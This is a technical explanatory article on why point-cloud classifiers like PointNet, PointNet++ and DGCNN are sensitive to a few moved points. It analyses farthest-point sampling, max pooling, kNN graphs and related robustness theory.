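# Why point-cloud networks that sample and group points are sensitive to a few moved points

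## How point-cloud networks sample, group and pool points

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates that describes the surface of an object or a scene. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and software can make them by scattering points over the faces of a 3D model. Robots and self-driving cars rely on neural networks that identify objects from point clouds. The clouds used in research are usually small, with about 1,000 points per object.

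Many of these networks are accurate on clean data but sensitive to very small edits. *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2020) showed that moving one point out of 1,024 can change the predicted class. A plain average over the cloud would give each point about a thousandth of the total weight, so this sensitivity probably comes partly from how the networks sample, group and pool points.

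### Why the order of the points must not matter

A computer stores a point cloud as a list, but the order of the list carries no information about the shape. A cloud of 1,024 points can be listed in 1,024! orders, a number with more than 2,600 digits, and a classifier should give the same answer for all of them.

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways to handle points that come in no fixed order. A plain network on sorted points reached only 45.0% accuracy, and no sorting rule keeps its order stable when 3D points shift slightly. An LSTM, which processes the points one after another, reached 78.5%. Symmetric functions, whose value does not depend on the order of their inputs, did better. Averaging each feature over all points gave 83.8%, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature, gave 87.1%. This margin in accuracy on clean data was the main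 experimental argument for max pooling, which many later networks also use.

Those figures come from ModelNet40, the standard benchmark for this task. It contains 12,311 computer-aided design models of man-made objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points evenly from each model's surface and rescaled the cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. Most later methods follow the same procedure, according to *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022).

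### PointNet: one shared function, one maximum

Take one such cloud, of a chair. PointNet in its plain form computes

f(x_1, …, x_n) = γ( max_i h(x_i) )

Here h is a small network with layers of width 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024. It turns a point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, the feature channels. The same h processes every point separately, so the other points don't affect the result. For the chair, the output is a matrix with 1,024 rows, one per point, and 1,024 columns, one per channel (the matching numbers are a coincidence). Max pooling keeps the largest entry in each column. A second network, γ, passes those 1,024 maxima through layers of width 512 and 256 and outputs 40 class scores.

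Plain PointNet does not sample or group points. It combines information across points only in the final max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each channel. The points that supply at least one of these values are the critical points, and they alone determine the network's summary of the cloud. There can be at most as many critical points as channels. With 1,024 points and 1,024 channels, this limit allows every point to be critical, but one point can supply the largest value in many channels. When Qi and colleagues plotted the critical points of sample shapes, they found something like a skeleton of the object.

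The full version of PointNet adds two alignment networks. One predicts a 3×3 matrix for the coordinates, and the other predicts a 64×64 matrix for the intermediate features. They raise accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. Each network pools over the whole cloud to produce its matrix, so each point's features depend indirectly on all the other points.

### PointNet++: sample, group, pool, repeat

PointNet does not group points into neighbourhoods, so it tends to miss fine local structure. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by applying small PointNets to local patches and then to groups of those patches. Each level needs a method for choosing where the patches go and which points belong to them.

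Farthest-point sampling (FPS) handles the first decision. It selects a subset of the points, the anchors, spread widely over the shape. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RadiusFPS*, set out the standard algorithm, which keeps a running distance D[i] for each point i:

1. Pick a random point as the first anchor, and set every D[i] to infinity.
2. Measure the distance from each point to the newest anchor. If it is smaller than D[i], replace D[i] with it.
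3. Make the point with the largest D[i] the next anchor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough anchors.

After each update, D[i] is the distance from point i to its nearest anchor. The covering radius is the largest D[i] after the last anchor is chosen. Each choice depends on all the earlier ones, so the procedure is hard to run in parallel, and changing one anchor can change those chosen after it.

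PointNet++ tests only one source of variation, the random starting point. Over ten random seeds, accuracy on ModelNet40 had a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. This suggests that the choice of starting point matters little on clean clouds, but it is weak evidence about a cloud in which someone has deliberately moved a point.

A grouping rule then collects the points around each anchor. Two are common:

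- **Ball query** takes the points within a fixed radius of the anchor, up to a cap. The size of the region stays constant and the number of points varies.
- **k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) search** takes the k closest points, however far away they are. The number stays constant and the size of the region varies.

On evenly sampled ModelNet40 clouds, the choice between ball query and k nearest neighbours (kNN) makes little difference to accuracy. Qi and colleagues measured 90.7% with a ball of radius 0.2 and 90.3% with 64 nearest neighbours. Using smaller neighbourhoods reduced accuracy more than switching methods did, to 89.1% for radius 0.1 and 89.3% for 16 neighbours. They preferred ball query because it fixes the scale of a patch, and speculated that kNN would generalise worse on very unevenly sampled clouds.

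The chair now passes through three levels. At the first, FPS picks 512 of the 1,024 points as anchors, and ball query gathers the points within 0.2 of each one. The network subtracts the anchor's coordinates from those of its neighbours to give each patch its own local frame. A small PointNet with max pooling then reduces each patch to 128 features. At the second level, FPS picks 128 of the 512 anchors, ball query uses a radius of 0.4, and each patch yields 256 features. The third level puts all 128 anchors in one group and pools them into 1,024 numbers, from which the final layers compute class scores. Plain PointNet is the same design with only the last level.

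As a rough estimate, suppose the object were a sphere of radius 1. A ball of radius r centred on its surface covers a share r²/4 of that surface. A patch would then hold about 10 of the 1,024 points at the first level and about 20 of the 512 anchors at the second, so each maximum would be taken over a small set. An object with less surface, such as a thin lamp, has more points in each ball.

Qi and colleagues reserved the name PointNet++ for versions that combine patches of several sizes, for instance radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 around the same anchor. They trained those versions on clouds with a random share of the points missing. The single-radius network described here is the simpler baseline from the same paper, and the two differ in how well they handle sparse clouds.

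### DGCNN: links between neighbours, and no sampling

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) introduced DGCNN in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*. The network captures local structure without FPS or anchors, and it keeps all 1,024 input points until the final pooling.

Instead each layer builds a kNN graph, which links every point to the k = 20 points closest to it. Each point also has a link to itself. The links have a direction, so point A can have B among its neighbours without B having A. A layer called edge convolution (EdgeConv) then computes a feature for each link and takes the maximum over the links of each point:

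new feature of i = max over neighbours j of h(x_i, x_j − x_i)

The first argument, x_i, gives the patch's location, and the second, x_j − x_i, describes the local shape relative to the patch's centre. For a single channel m, the simplest version of h is ReLU(θ_m · (x_j − x_i) + φ_m · x_i), where θ_m and φ_m are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network takes the maximum separately for each channel, so different neighbours can supply different parts of a point's new feature.

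DGCNN stacks four such layers, with 64, 64, 128 and 256 output channels. The first layer chooses each point's neighbours by distance in 3D space. Each later layer rebuilds the graph from the previous layer's features, so points with similar features, such as those on two legs of a table, can become neighbours even if they lie far apart on the object. The network then joins the outputs of all four layers into 512 numbers per point, expands them to 1,024 with a shared layer, and pools over the whole cloud. Wang and colleagues specify max/sum pooling for this step, so the summary need not come from maxima alone.

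Rebuilding the graph gave 92.9% accuracy on clean ModelNet40 data, compared with 92.2% when keeping the original 3D graph throughout. The value of k had a larger effect, with accuracy of 90.5% at k = 5 and 92.4% at k = 40. On the imaginary sphere above, the 20 nearest neighbours would extend about 0.28 from a point, somewhat further than the first-level balls of PointNet++.

Surveys can blur the difference between networks that sample and group points and those that only group them. Wu, Sun and Xiao (2023), in *CSI*, for example, list DGCNN alongside PointNet++ when they describe the usual pattern of sampling anchors and then grouping points around them. DGCNN doesn't sample anchors, so fragile anchors cannot explain its behavior.

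### Later networks that keep these parts

Later networks still use these components. In 2026, Yu and colleagues counted FPS as a core component of point-cloud networks. DGCNN is also still used as a backbone. *MS-Point* (2026) trained a DGCNN-based network with a new method and reached 93.6% on ModelNet40. Of the nine architectures that Ren and colleagues benchmarked, five use kNN and two use ball query.

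PointMLP, which uses neither attention nor graph convolution, reduces the cloud by FPS at every stage and builds its groups by kNN. *KAN or MLP?* (2025) briefly reviews the design. However, the reduced PointMLP baselines in *HyQuRP* (2026) keep kNN but drop FPS.

Transformers, which use attention to weigh the points in a set against one another, vary more in how they sample and group points. The first version of *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses FPS to thin the cloud at each stage, reducing 1,024 points to 256, 64, 16 and finally 4. Each remaining point takes the maximum of each feature over its 16 nearest neighbours. The network then averages the features over the final points before classification. Other transformers, such as *GFT* (2025), use FPS and kNN only once, at the start, to group the points into patches that serve as tokens.

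*Mamba3D* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins the same way but replaces the transformer with a state space model, whose computation grows only linearly with sequence length. Han, Wang and colleagues objected that max pooling loses information, so they combined neighbours with a weighted sum in which larger values get exponentially larger weights. This sum is still close to the maximum when one value is far above the rest.

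| Network | How it picks anchors | Neighbourhood | How it combines neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | no anchors | none | no local step |
| PointNet++ | FPS | ball query | max |
| DGCNN | no anchors | kNN, k = 20, rebuilt at each layer | max over links |
| Point Transformer, first version | FPS | kNN, k = 16 | attention, then max when thinning |
| Mamba3D | FPS | kNN | softmax-weighted sum |

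Some recent networks group points differently. Instead of using kNN grouping, Point Transformer V3 orders the points along a space-filling curve and cuts the sequence into groups of 1,024 (*How Many Tokens Do 3D Point Cloud Transformer Architectures Really Need?*, 2025). For a cloud of the usual benchmark size, one such group would hold the whole object.

### What "a few moved points" means

An attack on a classifier can be small in two separate senses. The point budget limits how many points may change. The displacement is how far a changed point moves. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, made the separation explicit by writing each altered point as

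p_i′ = p_i + a_i e_i

where a_i is 1 if the attack moves point i and 0 if it does not, and e_i is the shift. The number of ones is what the budget limits, and the length of e_i is the displacement. An attack with a budget of one might carry its point right across the object. Another might shift all 1,024 points by 0.01 each, which is tiny in displacement and has no budget limit at all. "A few moved points" refers to a budget of between one and a few dozen, whether or not there is also a cap on displacement.

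The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of tested clouds whose predicted class it changes. The success rate and the accuracy after the attack may not add up to 100%, because the network misclassifies some clouds before the attack.

Measuring displacement requires knowing which old point corresponds to which new one. When an attack adds or deletes points, some points have no counterpart, so *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) recommends two distances between whole clouds instead. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. The Chamfer distance is the average of these nearest-point distances. Kim and colleagues use a version of each that takes the larger of the values computed in the two directions.

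The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances can differ greatly for small perturbation budgets. Suppose an attack pulls one of 1,024 points 0.5 away from the surface. The Hausdorff distance is 0.5, but the Chamfer distance is only 0.5/1,024, or about 0.0005. Shifting every point by 0.01 gives about 0.01 on both measures. The second edit is therefore about 20 times larger than the first by Chamfer distance but 50 times smaller by Hausdorff distance. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) adds a Hausdorff term because a few outliers barely change the Chamfer distance.

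That Hausdorff term measures distance only from the altered cloud to the original, so it can miss a moved point. If an attack moves a point from the chair's leg exactly onto another point on the backrest, every point in the new cloud coincides with an original one and the distance is zero, however far the point moved. The two-way version also measures from the original cloud to the altered one, so it is above zero because the original leg point no longer has a match. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) also squares the distances, so 0.5 becomes 0.25. Published Hausdorff figures are comparable only when they use the same definition.

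Comparing results also requires care with units and test data. Kim and colleagues scaled their ModelNet40 clouds to a unit cube, while most others use a sphere of radius 1, so equal displacements may be different fractions of an object. They also tested on ScanObjectNN, a set of about 15,000 clouds in 15 categories, made from scans of 2,902 real indoor objects, with clutter and missing parts. Of its several variants, they used OBJ_BG, which includes background points, and called it the most challenging. *Channel-Level Relation to Attentive Aggregation with Neighborhood-Homogeneity Constraint for Point Cloud Analysis* (2026) instead describes PB_T50_RS as the most challenging variant. It lists PointNet at 68.2% and DGCNN at 78.1% on that variant without any attack, far below their unattacked scores on ModelNet40.

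## What one moved point does to farthest-point sampling and max pooling

Farthest-point sampling and max pooling both keep extremes, so moving one point can have a large effect on either.

### When FPS must select the moved point

Suppose one point of a cloud moves to a new position q. Let r be the covering radius of the other points after FPS picks m − 1 anchors from them alone. If q is farther than r from every other point, then FPS on the full cloud, with the same starting point and tie-breaking rule, picks q among its first m anchors.

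1. Suppose FPS has not selected q in its first m − 1 picks. (If it has, there is nothing left to prove.)
2. The running distance D[i] depends only on the anchors chosen so far, so an unselected q has no effect on the other points. The m − 1 picks are the same ones FPS makes without q.
3. After those picks, every other point has a running distance of at most r.
4. All the anchors are among the other points, so q is farther than r from each of them, and D[q] is larger than r.
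5. Point q therefore has the largest running distance, and FPS picks it as anchor m.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and FPS often picks an isolated point much earlier.

The size of r depends on the object, but a packing argument gives an upper bound. *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (Wilson, 2026) gives the key step. If the farthest unpicked point is at distance r from its nearest anchor, then each anchor was at least r from the earlier ones when FPS chose it, because otherwise FPS would have picked the unpicked point instead. The anchors and the unpicked point are therefore all at least r apart.

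Now suppose the other points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and m = 512. The 511 anchors and the leftover point make 512 points on the sphere, all at least r apart. Draw a round cap about each one, reaching halfway to a neighbour at distance r. The caps do not overlap, so their total area is at most that of the sphere. For m points this gives

r ≤ 4√(m − 1) / m

which is 0.177 for m = 512. Round caps also leave gaps between them and can cover at most about 91% of a sphere, which lowers the ceiling to about 0.168.

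So any point more than about 0.17 from all the others is certain to become one of the 512 anchors. That distance is less than a tenth of the sphere's diameter. An attacker can move the point that far straight outward, or inward toward the centre, which keeps it inside the unit sphere. Smaller moves will often be enough, because the 0.17 ceiling is based on tighter packing than FPS usually achieves. For an object with a quarter of the sphere's surface area, the ceiling is about half as high. Rescaling the cloud after the move makes no difference, because FPS only compares distances with each other.

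In networks that sample repeatedly, a point must move farther to be guaranteed to survive every level. The second level of PointNet++ keeps 128 anchors, for which the formula gives a distance of 0.35. The first Point Transformer keeps 256, 64, 16 and finally 4 points, for which it gives 0.25, 0.50, 0.97 and 1.73. A point inside the unit sphere is never more than 1 from the surface, so no inward move meets the condition for the last level. FPS may still pick the point there, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

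### How one selection changes the others

Eight points on a line, at 0, 1, 2.2, 3.2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, illustrate the knock-on effect. FPS starts from 0 and keeps four points. It picks 7 second because that point is farthest from 0. It picks 3.2 third because that point is 3.2 from its nearest selected point, while 4 is only 3 from its own. It then picks 5, at distance 1.8, and leaves 6 unselected.

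If the point at 6 moves to 11.9, FPS picks it second. FPS then picks the point at 5, which is 5 from its nearest anchor, over the point at 7, which is 4.9 from its nearest anchor. The last pick is the point at 2.2. Two of the four anchors have changed, but only one of the new anchors is the moved point.

| Position of the moved point | Anchors, in order of selection | Original anchors lost |
|---|---|---|
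| 6 (unmoved) | 0, 7, 3.2, 5 | none |
| 7.5 | 0, 7.5, 4, 2.2 | 7, 3.2 and 5 |
| 11.9 | 0, 11.9, 5, 2.2 | 7 and 3.2 |

A move of 1.5 replaces three anchors, while a move of 5.9 replaces two, so the number of anchors replaced does not grow steadily with displacement.

An even smaller shift can change the sample when the moved point is already an anchor. If 6 stays in place and 7 moves to 7.2 instead, the points at 3.2 and 4 tie for third pick. If 7 moves slightly farther, FPS chooses 4 and then 2.2. A shift of just over 0.2 on a line of length 7 therefore replaces two anchors, 3.2 and 5, that did not move.

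A new anchor reduces the running distance only for points closer to it than to any earlier anchor. If FPS picks q late, when every other point already has an anchor nearer than q, no other running distance changes. The later picks keep their order but come one step later, and the sample loses only the anchor that would have been picked last. An early pick can change much more of the selection, whereas late anchors mostly affect the points around them. In a related measurement on a scan of a dragon figurine, Yu and colleagues found that after the first stage of FPS, more than 90% of the distance updates in most iterations left the stored value unchanged.

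The anchors still cover the object well even if many of them change. If one of 512 anchors is the moved point, the other 511 still cover the sphere to within 0.177 by the same packing argument. PointNet++ also keeps half the points at its first level, so two unrelated selections would share about 256 anchors. Any harm to the network has to come from the patch around the moved point and from small differences in how other points are grouped.

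### Ties, random starts and gradients

Wilson stresses that the output of FPS depends on the starting point and on how ties are handled, so there is no single correct output. In one of Wilson's examples, the points are (0,0), (−2,3), (0,3), (2,3) and (0,4). Starting from (0,0), FPS picks (0,4) second, and these two points leave a covering radius of √5, or about 2.2. If (0,4) is missing, (−2,3) and (2,3) tie for second pick, and either choice leaves a covering radius of √13, or about 3.6.

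When two points tie for farthest, programs often take whichever comes first in the list. The selected anchors then depend on the order of the list, which is not supposed to affect a point-cloud network. Exact ties should be rare in randomly sampled clouds, but near-ties are probably common among a thousand candidates, and a tiny move is enough to change which point is selected.

FPS still selects an isolated point when the starting point is random. The packing ceiling holds for every start, so FPS always selects a point more than 0.17 from the rest of the sphere. The start does change which other anchors FPS picks, so an attack that relies on a particular change in those anchors may fail on the next run. A fair test of such an attack would repeat the run with several starts.

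The choice of anchors also has no useful gradient. FPS returns a list of indices that small moves usually leave unchanged, so its derivative is usually zero. At a tie, the list jumps and the derivative does not exist. Gradients still flow through the coordinates of the chosen points, but they only describe the effect of moving those points while the selection stays fixed. In the line example, the gradient at 6 does not show that moving the point to 7.5 will replace three anchors. A white-box attack can cause such a jump by accident, but its gradients do not guide it there. A gradient-free search runs the whole network on each trial cloud, so its results include the effect of any jump it happens to cause.

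### The same weakness in k-centre clustering

Outside point-cloud research, FPS is known as farthest-first traversal. Gonzalez published it in 1985 for k-centre clustering, which chooses k centres to minimise the radius, meaning the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre. The method's radius, r, is at most twice the smallest possible. The proof reuses the packing step: the k centres and the point farthest from them make k + 1 points at least r apart. Two of these points must share a centre in the best solution, and both lie within the best radius of that centre, so r is at most twice the best radius.

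K-centre clustering is itself sensitive to outliers because it minimises the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre, and a single far-off point sets that distance unless it gets a centre of its own. FPS therefore serves the k-centre objective when it picks an outlier. Ding, Yu and Wang (2019), in *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction*, note that the farthest point is "very likely to be an outlier" and that the resulting clusters can then be arbitrarily bad. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) restricts which points can be centres, partly because farthest-first traversal is likely to pick points that the algorithm later discards as outliers.

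Ding and colleagues change the task so that the algorithm may ignore z outliers. Each round picks at random from the (1 + ε)z farthest points, where ε is a small margin, instead of taking the single farthest point. With z = 12 and ε = 1, at least 12 of the 24 candidates are genuine.

This helps clustering more than it would help a network. An isolated point that is not drawn in one round is likely to be a candidate again in the next. If it remains a candidate for 511 rounds, its chance of never being drawn is (23/24)^511, or less than one in a billion. A clustering algorithm can tolerate a few wasted centres, but in PointNet++ each one still produces a patch and a set of features.

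Weighting by density deals with the isolated point more directly. Wu and colleagues draw anchors at random, weighting each point by how many of its nearest neighbours are closer than a threshold computed from the whole cloud. A point with no neighbour that close has weight zero and cannot become an anchor. In *Topologically Relevant Landmark Selection on Point Clouds*, a paper on finding loops and voids, Zhang and Ting (2026) likewise found that plain FPS selected many outliers, and they describe a density-aware version as a partial remedy.

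### PointNet's stability theorem

Max pooling has its own guarantee, and people sometimes read more into it than it contains. In plain PointNet, the pooled value of channel k is u_k = max_i h_k(x_i), where h is the function that the network applies to each point separately. Qi and colleagues proved that every cloud S has a critical set C_S and a larger set N_S with two properties:

- any cloud that contains all of C_S and stays within N_S gives exactly the same output as S;
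- C_S has at most K points, where K is the number of channels.

To prove this, let C_S contain one point that reaches the maximum u_k for each channel k, and let N_S be all positions where h does not exceed u_k in any channel. Deleting a point outside C_S cannot lower a maximum, and adding a point from N_S cannot raise one.

Moving a point amounts to deleting it in one place and adding it in another. The theorem therefore implies that the output does not change if the point was not critical and lands inside N_S, however far it moves.

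The theorem's guarantee does not cover critical points, and with K = 1,024, every point in a cloud of the usual size could be critical. A narrower pooling layer would lower the limit on the number of critical points, but Qi and colleagues found that widening the layer from 64 to 1,024 channels raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. The theorem also does not limit how much the output changes once a point leaves N_S. The paper's claim that small corruptions "are not likely to change the output" is a reasonable expectation about trained networks, but the proof does not establish it.

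The full version of PointNet also has two alignment networks, which each pool 1,024 channels of their own and whose results affect every point. The output is certain to stay the same only if the edit preserves three critical sets, which could hold a combined total of up to 3,072 points, three times the size of the cloud.

Adding a point can harm a maximum more than deleting one. If the point that supplies u_k disappears, the channel falls only to the second-largest value, and on a densely sampled surface a close neighbour probably supplies a similar one. A point in a new position can raise the channel to whatever value h_k takes there. Tests by Qi and colleagues fit this pattern. When half the points were removed, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points if FPS chose the ones to keep, and by 3.8 if the removal was random. With outliers making up 20% of the points, accuracy stayed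 above 80%, but only for networks trained on clouds with outliers. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) attributes PointNet's claimed robustness to the critical points. These points explain the result for missing points much better than the one for outliers.

### How far one point can shift a maximum or a mean

Suppose each channel of h changes by at most L per unit of distance that a point moves. If one of n points moves by d, its value in each channel changes by at most L·d. The maximum over all the points can change by that full amount, but the mean can change by at most L·d/n, because only one of its n terms has changed.

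For n = 1,024 and d = 0.5, the limits are 0.5L for the maximum and about 0.0005L for the mean. Moving more points by the same distance raises the limit for the mean but not for the maximum.

| Edit to a cloud of 1,024 points | Largest shift of a max-pooled channel | Largest shift of a mean-pooled channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point moves by 0.5 | 0.5L | 0.0005L |
| 32 points move by 0.5 | 0.5L | 0.016L |
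| all 1,024 points move by 0.01 | 0.01L | 0.01L |

Max pooling is at a disadvantage only when the edit is concentrated on a few points. The two limits are equal when the whole cloud is jittered slightly.

Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025) proved the general version in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest possible L. For sets of fixed size M, they measure the distance between two sets by pairing their points and adding up the distances within the pairs. Under this measure, max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and mean pooling has a constant of 1/M. For a whole network, they multiply the pooling constant by the constants of the layers before and after it.

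Because of those other layers, the factor of 1,024 does not carry over directly to accuracy. A mean-pooled network trains its own h and its own final layers, which may amplify small differences more strongly than those of a max-pooled network. Nikolentzos and Skianis also compared the limits with the differences between pairs of ModelNet40 clouds, and found them tight for the mean and loose for the maximum. Ordinary clouds rarely produce the worst case for max pooling, but an attacker searches for it. In their small networks, adding one far-off point lowered accuracy by 20.1 percentage points with max pooling and 2.0 with mean pooling, a ratio of about ten.

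The value of L matters as much as the pooling rule. Zheng, Li and colleagues argue in *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (2023) that a trained h is not reliably smooth away from its training data, so its response to an outlier is unpredictable. They replace h with fixed sines and cosines of the coordinates, which always lie between −1 and 1. Moving one point, however far, can then shift a channel's maximum by at most 2 and its mean over 1,024 points by at most about 0.002.

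Averaging also protects less when n is small. By the earlier rough estimate, a first-level patch in PointNet++ holds about 10 points, so a mean over the patch would reduce one point's influence by a factor of 10 instead of 1,024.

Nikolentzos and Skianis proved that an attention-weighted sum can lack a finite Lipschitz constant under any of the three distances they studied. But their proof uses points with arbitrarily large coordinates, so it does not rule out a finite constant for clouds that fit inside a unit sphere.

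### Hausdorff and Wasserstein distance

Max pooling has a tighter limit than L·d. A moved point raises a channel by at most L times the distance from its new position to the nearest original point, because that original point already counted toward the old maximum. Leaving its old position lowers a channel by at most L times the distance from that position to the nearest point of the new cloud. Both distances are at most the two-way Hausdorff distance between the clouds, so a max-pooled channel changes by at most L times that distance.

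This explains why a long move can be harmless. When the point moves from the chair's leg onto the backrest, d may be close to 1, but the two-way Hausdorff distance is only the gap the point leaves on the leg.

For mean pooling, the relevant measure is instead the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one cloud into the other. A mean-pooled channel changes by at most L times this distance. If one of 1,024 points moves by d, the distance between the original and altered clouds is at most d/1,024.

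The type of pooling also determines which functions a network can approximate. Qi and colleagues proved that PointNet, which uses max pooling, can approximate any function of a cloud that is continuous in Hausdorff distance, given enough channels. According to *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024), a survey, Bueno and Hylton showed in 2021 that mean-pooled networks can likewise approximate any function that is uniformly continuous in Wasserstein distance. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) summarises the same result. *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026) shows that mean-pooled networks remain continuous when the points' coordinates have no fixed bound, provided the features don't grow too fast with distance.

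Continuity alone is a weak form of robustness, because a continuous function can still be so steep that a Wasserstein distance of 0.0005 changes the class. The theory does show which edits count as small under each kind of pooling. Moving one point among 1,024 is always a small edit for a mean-pooled network but can be a large one for a max-pooled network.

Max pooling is a good choice for uneven scans because it is less sensitive than mean pooling to how densely each part is sampled. If a scanner records one leg of the chair ten times more densely than the others, the new points lie on the same surface, so the Hausdorff distance between the even and uneven scans is close to zero and a max-pooled feature changes little. The Wasserstein distance is much larger because a bigger share of the points now sits on that leg, which also shifts a mean-pooled feature.

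### The median and its breakdown point

Statisticians measure resistance to outliers by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must change to push the result arbitrarily far. It is 1/n for the maximum and the mean, because changing one of the n values is enough, and one half for the median.

The median of 1,024 values is the average of the 512th and 513th in sorted order. If one value changes, the new median lies between the average of the original 511th and 512th values and the average of the original 513th and 514th, no matter how far the point moved. When the values near the middle are close together, the median shifts very little.

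Moving one point can sometimes shift the median substantially. If 512 values are 0 and 512 are 1, the median is 0.5, and changing a single 1 to 0 lowers it to 0. In the worst case, one point can shift the median by L·d/2, which is half the limit for the maximum and 512 times the limit for the mean. The breakdown point overstates the mean's sensitivity here because it allows the corrupted value to be arbitrarily large. A point confined to the unit sphere can move at most 2, so it can shift the mean by at most 2L/1,024.

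Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode*, compared pooled PointNet features before and after adding 50% outliers. The maximum changed most, but the mean and median also changed, by similar amounts. That much contamination is near the median's breakdown point, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of moving one point or even a few dozen.

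A more practical objection to the median is that it can leave out parts of a shape. Qi and colleagues plotted a sample of PointNet's channels and found that each responded strongly in its own region of space. If fewer than half of a chair's points lie in such a region, they have little effect on that channel's median, and the summary can omit a leg or an armrest. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that learned features depend on max pooling to perform well. A network that pools by the median would probably also need a different per-point function.

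## What one moved point does to neighbourhoods and edge convolution

Moving one point can change farthest-point sampling's choice of anchors anywhere on the object. A kNN graph changes more locally. DGCNN's first graph lists each point's 20 nearest neighbours, and one moved point alters only a few of these lists. The effect on the prediction depends mainly on where the point lands and how the later layers pass the change on.

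### How many links change

A cloud of 1,024 points with k = 20 has 20,480 links, leaving out each point's link to itself. Suppose one point moves along the surface to a distant spot. Three sets of links change:

- The moved point gets 20 new neighbours, so all of its own links change.
- The points that used to list it lose it, and each fills the gap with its former 21st-nearest neighbour.
- The points around its new position gain it, and each drops its former 20th-nearest neighbour.

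Bahadır and Ceyhan (2016), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Copies of Weakly Connected Digraphs*, worked out which links appear and vanish when a new point joins a kNN graph. Moving a point is the same as deleting it and then inserting it at its new position.

Each point appears in exactly 20 lists on average, because the 1,024 lists have 20,480 entries in total. A typical long move along the surface therefore changes about 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 links, or 0.3% of the total. This figure is calculated from the definition of the graph, not measured on a trained network.

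Individual points differ from the average. In a ten-point example by Bahadır and Ceyhan with k = 2, one point appears in no list and another appears in four. The differences shrink in large, dense clouds. *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading* (2010) proves that the number of points linked to an interior point approaches k, whether links count in either direction or only when mutual. The number of lists that contain the point lies between those two counts, so it approaches k too. But the proof requires k to be much larger than the logarithm of the number of points. In DGCNN, k is 20 and the logarithm is about 7, so the result is only a rough guide.

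Shorter moves change fewer links. On the imaginary sphere of radius 1, a point's 20 nearest neighbours lie within about 0.28 of it, so its old and new neighbourhoods overlap unless it moves more than about 0.56. After a move of 0.1, the two neighbourhoods still share about three quarters of their area, and only about 14 links change.

Linderman, Mishne and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components and Applications in Data Science*, likewise note that adding one point affects the links only locally. Shifting many points slightly can damage the graph more. In one example, a small shift of regularly spaced points immediately splits off a cluster in the 4-nearest-neighbour graph.

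The moved point's disappearance from its old neighbours' lists probably matters little. Wang and colleagues found that a DGCNN trained on 1,024 points still performed reasonably when half the points were randomly removed at test time. Removing half the points replaces about 10 of the 20 neighbours in every remaining list, whereas moving one point replaces a single neighbour in about 20 lists. Any large effect is therefore more likely to come from the point's new position than from its absence from the old one.

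### Stone's lemma: how many lists one point can enter

An attacker might look for a position where the moved point appears in far more than 20 neighbour lists. Charles Stone proved a limit on this number in 1977, as Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020) recount in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*. He used it to prove that the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a point by a vote among the nearest examples, approaches the lowest possible error rate as the data grow.

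Stone's lemma states that a point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most c·k other points, where the constant c depends only on the number of dimensions. *Topics in Random Matrices and Statistical Machine Learning* (2018) presents a proof that uses cones:

1. Cover all of space with narrow cones whose tips meet at the moved point q. Make them so narrow that any two points in the same cone are less than 60° apart as viewed from q.
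2. In each cone, mark the k points closest to q.
3. Take an unmarked point y and a marked point z in the same cone. In the triangle q, y, z, the angle at q is less than 60°, so the opposite side, from y to z, is not the longest. Since z is at least as close to q as y is, the longest side must run from q to y. So z is closer to y than q is.
4. This holds for all k marked points in the cone, so they fill y's list and leave no place for q.
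5. Only marked points can have q in their lists, and there are at most k of them per cone.

For three dimensions, Bahadır and Ceyhan give a constant of 12, so with k = 20 one point can appear in at most 12 × 20 = 240 of the other 1,023 points' neighbour lists.

An artificial cloud can reach this limit. It has a tight cluster of 20 points at each of the 12 corners of an icosahedron, q at the centre, and all other points far away. Each clustered point has 19 neighbours in its own cluster and one place left in its list. The centre is at distance 1 from each corner and the nearest other corner is at distance 1.05, so q fills that place in all 240 lists. Real objects rarely look like this, so it should be unusual for a point to appear in far more than 20 lists in DGCNN's first graph.

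The limit is much weaker in DGCNN's later, feature-based graphs. The second graph uses 64 features per point, and *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on the constant that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In 64 dimensions, one point q can enter every other point's list. The 64 axes provide 128 directions that are at least 90° apart. If the other 1,023 points form 52 tight clusters of at most 20, each at distance 1 from q along a different one of these directions, the clusters are at least 1.41 from each other. The closest point outside each cluster is then q, so q enters all 1,023 lists.

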